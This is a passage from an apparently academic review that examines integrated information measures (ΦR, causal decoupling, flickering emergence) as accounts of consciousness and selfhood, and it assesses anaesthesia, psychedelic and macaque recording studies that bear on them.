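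Which feature counts as emergent can depend on which features are chosen as the parts. For two light switches that nobody touches, the parity is emergent when each switch is a part. If the parts are instead the parity and the first switch, the second switch becomes causally emergent, because neither part alone predicts it.

Rosas and colleagues grant that emergence is always relative to a chosen set of parts, and they list the effect of changing the parts as an open problem. In their review, Mediano and colleagues describe this dependence as a feature of the theory rather than a fault, because a theory about wholes and parts ought to give a different answer when the parts are different. They also follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes in treating probabilities as descriptions of what someone knows, and the choice of variables as part of that knowledge.

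This is a good defence of a theory of emergence, but not of a measure of consciousness. If ΦR measures consciousness, the parity system is conscious under one description and not under the other, although nothing about it has changed. Whether a patient is awake under anaesthesia can't depend on which variables the anaesthetist prefers. Negro makes the same assumption when he writes that consciousness is clearly not relative to an observer.

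IIT's own rule is to use the description with the most integrated information. Applying that rule to ΦR, across every possible choice of variables, would give the switch and the coin 0.531 bits of consciousness. Taking the lowest value instead would leave the original parity system with none.

A more promising answer is that some parts are physically real and others are not. Two bits may sit in different places on a chip, while their parity need not have a particular location. Luppi and colleagues could say that neurons, or groups of neurons, are the real parts of a brain. But ΦR does not include the facts that make a part real, so they would need a further theory to identify the real parts. They also say that the right scale is still unknown. The problem is practical too, because each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of sources. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a system with synergy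 under every reasonable choice of parts might have a stronger kind of emergence, which would help if "reasonable" could be defined.

Negro gives a different answer in defending Hoel's theory against Dewhurst. He argues that an experimenter's interventions detect from outside something that the system has in itself. Since consciousness does not depend on observers, the scale at which IIT locates it cannot depend on them either. This argument works only for someone who already accepts that IIT has correctly identified consciousness, which Luppi and colleagues do not assume.

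Negro's emergentism is also much bolder than theirs. On his view, the causal powers of the parts fuse into a new power of the whole, which then constrains what the parts do. He denies that consciousness supervenes on its basis, partly because supervenience is instantaneous and partly because it would leave the parts' powers in place alongside those of the whole. The 2021 account is acceptable to a physicalist because it has those two features.

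### Bats, modes and qualia

Nagel chose the bat because it perceives the world by echolocation, which people cannot do. He argued that someone could know all about a bat's nervous system and still not know what it is like to be a bat. Imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

Luppi and colleagues think Nagel made the problem harder by concentrating on details. They distinguish qualia, such as the redness of a particular apple, from modes of consciousness, which are broad ways of experiencing. Their examples of modes include the loss of self in deep meditation and the general feel of depression. Someone who has taken LSD may have one hallucination after another, so the qualia keep changing while the mode stays the same. They argue that we may be able to understand a bat's modes of consciousness even if we can't understand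 its qualia.

According to IIT 3.0, the shape of a system's cause-and-effect structure determines how an experience feels, and how irreducible the structure is to its parts determines the amount of consciousness. If this were right, the structure would specify what a particular bat was experiencing at a particular moment. But the elements of such structures differ from system to system, so a bat's might have nothing in common with a person's. The atoms of ΦID are the same for any system with the same number of parts, which makes comparison easier, but they carry no information about what the bat perceives.

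The account disagrees with Nagel less than it seems to. He allowed that we can use bats' structure and behaviour to attribute general types of experience to them, such as pain, fear and hunger. But he argued that each of these also has a specific character that we cannot conceive.

Luppi and colleagues propose two routes for matching atoms with modes. In the a posteriori route, researchers would start with experience. They would record the brains of people who report, say, a loss of self, and find out which atoms have changed from the normal waking state. In the a priori route, they would start with what an atom does, predict what experience should go with it, and test the prediction by changing the atom. Luppi and colleagues' proposal that causal decoupling corresponds to selfhood is an example of the a priori route.

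Comparing people's reports with measurements of their brains may not show what an information atom is like. Suppose that causal decoupling fell whenever people reported losing their sense of self. That would be very useful to a doctor, who might then detect the same change in a patient who could not speak. But the reports would mean most to people who had had the experience, and someone who had not would learn little about it from the number. Drugs also alter many atoms at once, along with much else in the brain, so it would be difficult to attribute the change in experience to any one atom.

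Bats pose a further difficulty because they cannot report anything. Applying the results to them requires assuming that an atom corresponds to the same mode in a very different brain, and there is no obvious way to check this. Two laboratories could also assign different modes to the same recording if they used different redundancy rules or divided the brain differently. The method might support a claim that a bat's brain resembles a dreaming person's more than a waking one's, but this comparison of structure would not answer Nagel's question.

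### Does emergence hold from moment to moment?

Much of the philosophical debate that bears on the 2021 paper is about the ideas it builds on. Dewhurst's preprint, which came out before the paper, is about Hoel's theory. In a 2020 article, Ignacio Cea interpreted IIT as a functionalist form of emergentism. Negro does not discuss the 2021 paper.

Varley (2022) does respond to it directly in *Flickering Emergences*, though he writes as a complex systems researcher, not a philosopher. He points out that mutual information is an average. We can calculate each step's contribution, and some are negative, which means that the present state made what happened next look less likely than it would have otherwise.

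In the parity system, a step contributes about +0.85 bits when the parity stays the same and about −2.32 bits when it flips. Since it flips one time in ten, the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. The system is emergent on average, but anyone relying on its emergent feature is misled at one step in ten. Varley calls this "flickering emergence". In a two-part system of his own, the causal decoupling atom was positive on average but negative for 5 of the 16 possible transitions.

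How much this flickering matters depends on what emergence is. If emergence is only a tool for prediction, flickering is not a problem, because every model sometimes fails. Modelling the heart as a pump, in Varley's example, works well until the heart fibrillates. But Luppi and colleagues link causal decoupling to the self. If the two are identical, Varley argues, then the sense of self, or even conscious awareness, should flicker too, and people should be able to notice or report it.

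Luppi and colleagues describe modes as more or less extended in time, so they could reply that a mode corresponds to the average over some period, not to any single step. They would then have to say how long the period is. They would also have to accept that what a person's experience is like now depends partly on what their brain does at other times, which is an odd thing to say about an experience.

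## What brain recordings show

In their 2021 paper, Luppi and colleagues propose that causal decoupling is what makes a system a self. People who take LSD or meditate deeply sometimes report that their sense of self has dissolved, although they remain vividly conscious. The paper's main empirical prediction is that their brains should have less causal decoupling than usual during these experiences, while ΦR as a whole should not fall much.

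### The self as causal decoupling

Luppi and colleagues chose causal decoupling because, of the 16 atoms, only this one picks out a lasting collective entity that must be considered separately from the parts to predict what they will do together. They argue, against David Hume's view of the self as a bundle of perceptions, that a whole can persist while its parts change, as the parity does in the parity system.

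Persistence is plausibly part of being a self, but it can't be enough. If it were, two untouched light switches in different houses would be a self to some degree, because their parity persists in the same way. Luppi and colleagues accept that selfhood comes in degrees and extends down to paramecia, but they also describe a self as standing apart from its environment, and the pair of switches has no boundary separating it from its surroundings.

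Luppi, Mediano and colleagues distinguish selfhood from the sense of self, which is an organism's perception of its own selfhood. A paramecium may have selfhood but presumably has no sense of it, because that takes some ability to monitor oneself. They therefore have two possible explanations of ego dissolution. Either causal decoupling falls and the person correctly perceives that there is less of a self, or causal decoupling stays the same and the drug or meditation impairs the person's perception of their own selfhood.

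They also decline to rule out a sense of self without selfhood, though they find it unlikely. They compare it to anosognosia, in which patients firmly deny an obvious disability. Every combination of report and recording then has an explanation:

| The person reports | Causal decoupling falls | Causal decoupling stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of self | Less selfhood, correctly perceived | Selfhood intact but misperceived |
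| No loss of self | A mistaken sense of self | Selfhood intact and correctly perceived |

An experiment that measures only causal decoupling and what people report therefore can't refute the claim that selfhood is causal decoupling. Researchers could make the claim testable by committing in advance to the first explanation and predicting that people with larger falls in decoupling will report stronger ego dissolution. They could also test separately how well people on LSD perceive their other mental states. If that ability is intact, misperception is a less plausible explanation.

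The prediction about ΦR is easier to test. People on LSD are conscious whichever explanation is right, so a large fall in ΦR would count against using it to measure how conscious someone is.

Luppi and colleagues also suggest an experiment without drugs. They imagine a forest where a fruit is edible only if it is both red and sweet-smelling, so an animal has to combine sight and smell to find food. They expect such environments to favour synergy in the brain. In virtual reality, researchers could instead give people unrelated sights, sounds and touches, which should reduce causal decoupling and weaken the sense of self. Closely coordinated stimulation should reduce ego dissolution in people who have taken a psychedelic.

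The virtual-reality test would avoid the many other effects that drugs have on the brain. However, the synergy in the forest concerns whether a fruit is edible, and it need not produce causal decoupling, which concerns the brain's own next state. Unrelated stimuli are also confusing, so they might make people feel strange for reasons unconnected with synergy. A good control group would get stimuli that are just as unpredictable but match across the senses.

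### Does ΦR follow consciousness?

The prediction about the self matters only if ΦR is related to consciousness. The most direct evidence comes from *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, eLife, 2024). They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to compare two ways of losing consciousness.

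One group consisted of healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol (15 according to the main text, 16 according to the methods). Anaesthetists raised the dose until the volunteers stopped responding to speech and only physical stimulation would rouse them. The scans covered eight minutes each of wakefulness, deep anaesthesia and recovery. The other consisted of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness after brain injury.

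Luppi and colleagues divided each brain into 454 regions and calculated ΦR for every pair of regions, which gave 102,831 values per scan. They treated the signals as Gaussian and used the minimum-mutual-information rule for redundancy. They then looked for connections that changed in the same direction in three comparisons: patients against awake volunteers, anaesthesia against wakefulness, and anaesthesia against recovery. This design is sensible because a side effect of propofol should not appear in the patients, nor damage from an injury in the volunteers.

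ΦR fell in some connections in all three comparisons. Nearly all the regions with consistent falls belonged to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or remember the past. The falls in the middle of the frontal lobe and towards the back of the brain also appeared when the researchers used a coarser map of the brain or a stricter statistical threshold. ΦR rose in other connections, especially at the sides of the frontal lobe, but these increases were less robust.

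The paper gives little idea of how large the changes were. Its overall figure, −25.37, is the sum of the F-scores for the significant connections. An F-score depends on both the size and the consistency of a difference, so the sum shows that decreases outweighed increases but not how much ΦR a person loses under anaesthesia.

The original whole-minus-sum Φ showed no shared decreases, only increases. This favours ΦR for anyone who expects integrated information to fall with consciousness. It also suggests that redundancy fell. Φ is ΦR minus the redundancy that persists, so if ΦR falls in a connection and Φ does not, that redundancy must have fallen at least as much as ΦR. Anaesthesia may therefore have reduced several kinds of information together, in which case the fall in ΦR is not specific to integration.

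eLife published the reviews alongside the paper. The editors called the evidence convincing but noted that it relied on a single analysis tool. One reviewer doubted that functional MRI is the right scale for studying how the brain processes information, since each signal summarises millions of neurons. Luppi and colleagues replied that they use ΦR as a large-scale indicator and do not claim that it causes consciousness or is identical to it.

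Another reviewer questioned how measuring pairs of regions could reveal a core of many regions working together. They also pointed out that the measures have no direction, although the paper describes some regions as gateways for information and others as broadcasters. Finally, they asked whether the figure for recovery was the wrong way round, because the change from recovery to anaesthesia looked like the opposite of the change from wakefulness to anaesthesia. The caption in the final version still describes the subtraction in the same order. The claim that ΦR returns on waking depends on that comparison.

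If the labelling is the only problem, the study supports the claim that ΦR between certain regions falls when people become unresponsive and recovers when they wake. The theory is about the integrated information of the whole brain, which the study does not measure. Unresponsive people are also sometimes conscious. Some of the patients may have been minimally conscious, and Luppi and colleagues cite a report of dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia.

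In 2021, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues offered the default mode network as preliminary support for their hypothesis about selfhood, because it is highly synergistic and LSD disrupts it during ego dissolution. The 2024 paper maps synergy in 100 healthy people and describes it as "persistent synergy", which would be causal decoupling. But its formula measures all the synergistic information about the next state, including downward causation. The XOR gate beside a coin toss, for example, would score a full bit despite having no causal decoupling. The map therefore can't show whether the default mode network is rich in causal decoupling, the atom that is supposed to make a self.

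### Synergy under psychedelics

*Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the prediction because it analyses recordings of people on psychedelic drugs. The recordings used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and is much faster than functional MRI. Fifteen people had taken LSD, 19 ketamine and 14 psilocybin, and each was also recorded on a placebo.

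For each recording, Liardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of ten brain regions and split each set into two groups of five. They fitted a linear model that predicts the next state of all ten regions from their present state, then used PID to divide the information the two groups carry about that next state into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Synergy fell with all three drugs, as one might expect from the hypothesis. But redundant and unique information fell too, because the total information about the next state was lower.

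The obvious remedy is to divide each atom by the total. Liardi and colleagues show why this misleads, with a model in which two correlated sources make equal contributions to a target and random noise is added. Their model gives these figures under the minimum-mutual-information rule:

| Noise variance | Total information (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy as a share of the total |
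|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

The sources combine in the same way in both rows, and only the noise differs. Someone who looked only at the shares would wrongly conclude that one system relies mostly on synergy and the other mostly on redundancy.

Liardi and colleagues instead compare each system with many random systems that have the same total information. If a brain has more synergy than 80% of them, its normalised synergy is 0.8. On this measure, synergy rose and redundancy fell with all three drugs, whereas dividing by the total had mostly shown no significant change.

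The new method also made the results less dependent on the redundancy rule. Liardi and colleagues compared each person's change in synergy under two rules. When they divided by the total, the correlations between the two rules were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. When they used the random systems as the standard, all three were between 0.69 and 0.79. This agreement is reassuring, but each drug had fewer than 20 participants, and the choice of random systems is an assumption, because nobody knows what a realistic random brain would look like. Liardi and colleagues partly address this by building some of the comparison systems from connections estimated in the real recordings, which gave similar results.

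The rise in normalised synergy is not clear evidence against the selfhood hypothesis, even though the 2021 paper suggests that someone on LSD may be in a "low-synergy mode". Liardi and colleagues measured total synergy, which would still rise if causal decoupling fell but downward causation rose by more. Their main analysis also doesn't relate synergy to people's ratings of how strongly they felt their ego dissolve. A proper test would need both the separate atoms and those ratings.

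The hypothesis is also ambiguous. Luppi and colleagues predict "diminished levels" of causal decoupling without saying whether they mean the raw amount or the amount relative to the total. They should choose between these measures before seeing the data, because synergy moved in opposite directions on the two, and the choice could decide whether a future study confirms or contradicts the prediction.

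The raw figures raise a further problem, because if every kind of information falls under LSD, ΦR may well fall too, although people on LSD are hardly less conscious. Liardi and colleagues did not calculate ΦR, so this is only a possibility, but it is worth checking in the same recordings.

### What this means for the ΦR-ing ratio

The ΦR-ing ratio is also a share of the total, since it divides ΦR by TDMI, so it is open to the same objection. Suppose that the next activity of each of two brain regions is some fraction of their combined present activity, plus independent noise. Raising the fraction strengthens the coupling without changing the pattern of connections:

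| Fraction | TDMI (bits) | ΦR (bits) | ΦR-ing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 1.198 | 0.586 | 0.49 |

The strongly coupled pair has about 27 times as much ΦR but a much lower ratio. On the paper's interpretation, it is less efficient at turning information into consciousness, although both pairs have the same design. The ratio still correctly describes what share of the information is ΦR. But if two brains differ in TDMI, as brains on LSD and placebo do, a difference in the ratio needn't mean that they are organised differently.

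Comparing ΦR with its value in random systems that have the same TDMI might solve this. Liardi and colleagues have applied their method only to PID and leave the extension to ΦID for future work.

### Looking for one emergent feature

All these studies calculate atoms or totals, which requires a redundancy rule, but the Ψ test for a single chosen feature doesn't need one. In a 2020 paper, Rosas and colleagues applied the test to recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain, made while the animal reached for things.

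They trained a program to estimate the position of the wrist from the electrodes at each moment, and used this estimate as the feature. They could not use the actual position, because the electrodes miss much of the activity that controls it, so it does not supervene on the recorded signals. For predictions 8 milliseconds ahead, Ψ was 1.275, so the estimate was causally emergent. The estimate predicted almost nothing about any single electrode (0.049 at most), which suggests that much of the emergence was causal decoupling. Ψ stayed positive up to about a fifth of a second ahead. When they shuffled the wrist positions in time and retrained the program, Ψ was significantly lower.

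This result shows clearly that the test can work on real brain data, but it is not evidence about consciousness, because the macaque was awake throughout and the feature was an estimate of its wrist position. The feature's high causal decoupling is also a slight problem for the idea that causal decoupling is selfhood.

A positive Ψ is hard to get with many electrodes because the test subtracts shared information once for every electrode that carries it. If all 64 electrodes carried the same 0.1 bits about the feature's future, the test would subtract 6.4 bits instead of 0.1. It could easily miss a real emergent feature, and the problem gets worse as the number of electrodes grows.

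Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct this in stages. The first correction adds back the information that all the parts share, multiplied by one less than the number of parts. In the example, that is 63 × 0.1 = 6.3 bits, leaving the correct subtraction of 0.1 bits. Further corrections handle information that only some parts share, but take more computing time. Sas and colleagues report that the new estimators detect emergence in simulated and real flocks.

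A drawback of the corrections is that they need a redundancy rule. They are probably still worth using for a brain with a lot of redundancy, but a researcher who gets a positive result only after correction should check it under more than one rule.

Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who applied the same decomposition to language models and found that synergy was concentrated in the middle layers and absent before training. This suggests that synergy can develop as a system learns. It isn't evidence that the models are conscious unless integrated information measures consciousness in machines, and recordings from anaesthetised volunteers and injured patients can't establish that.
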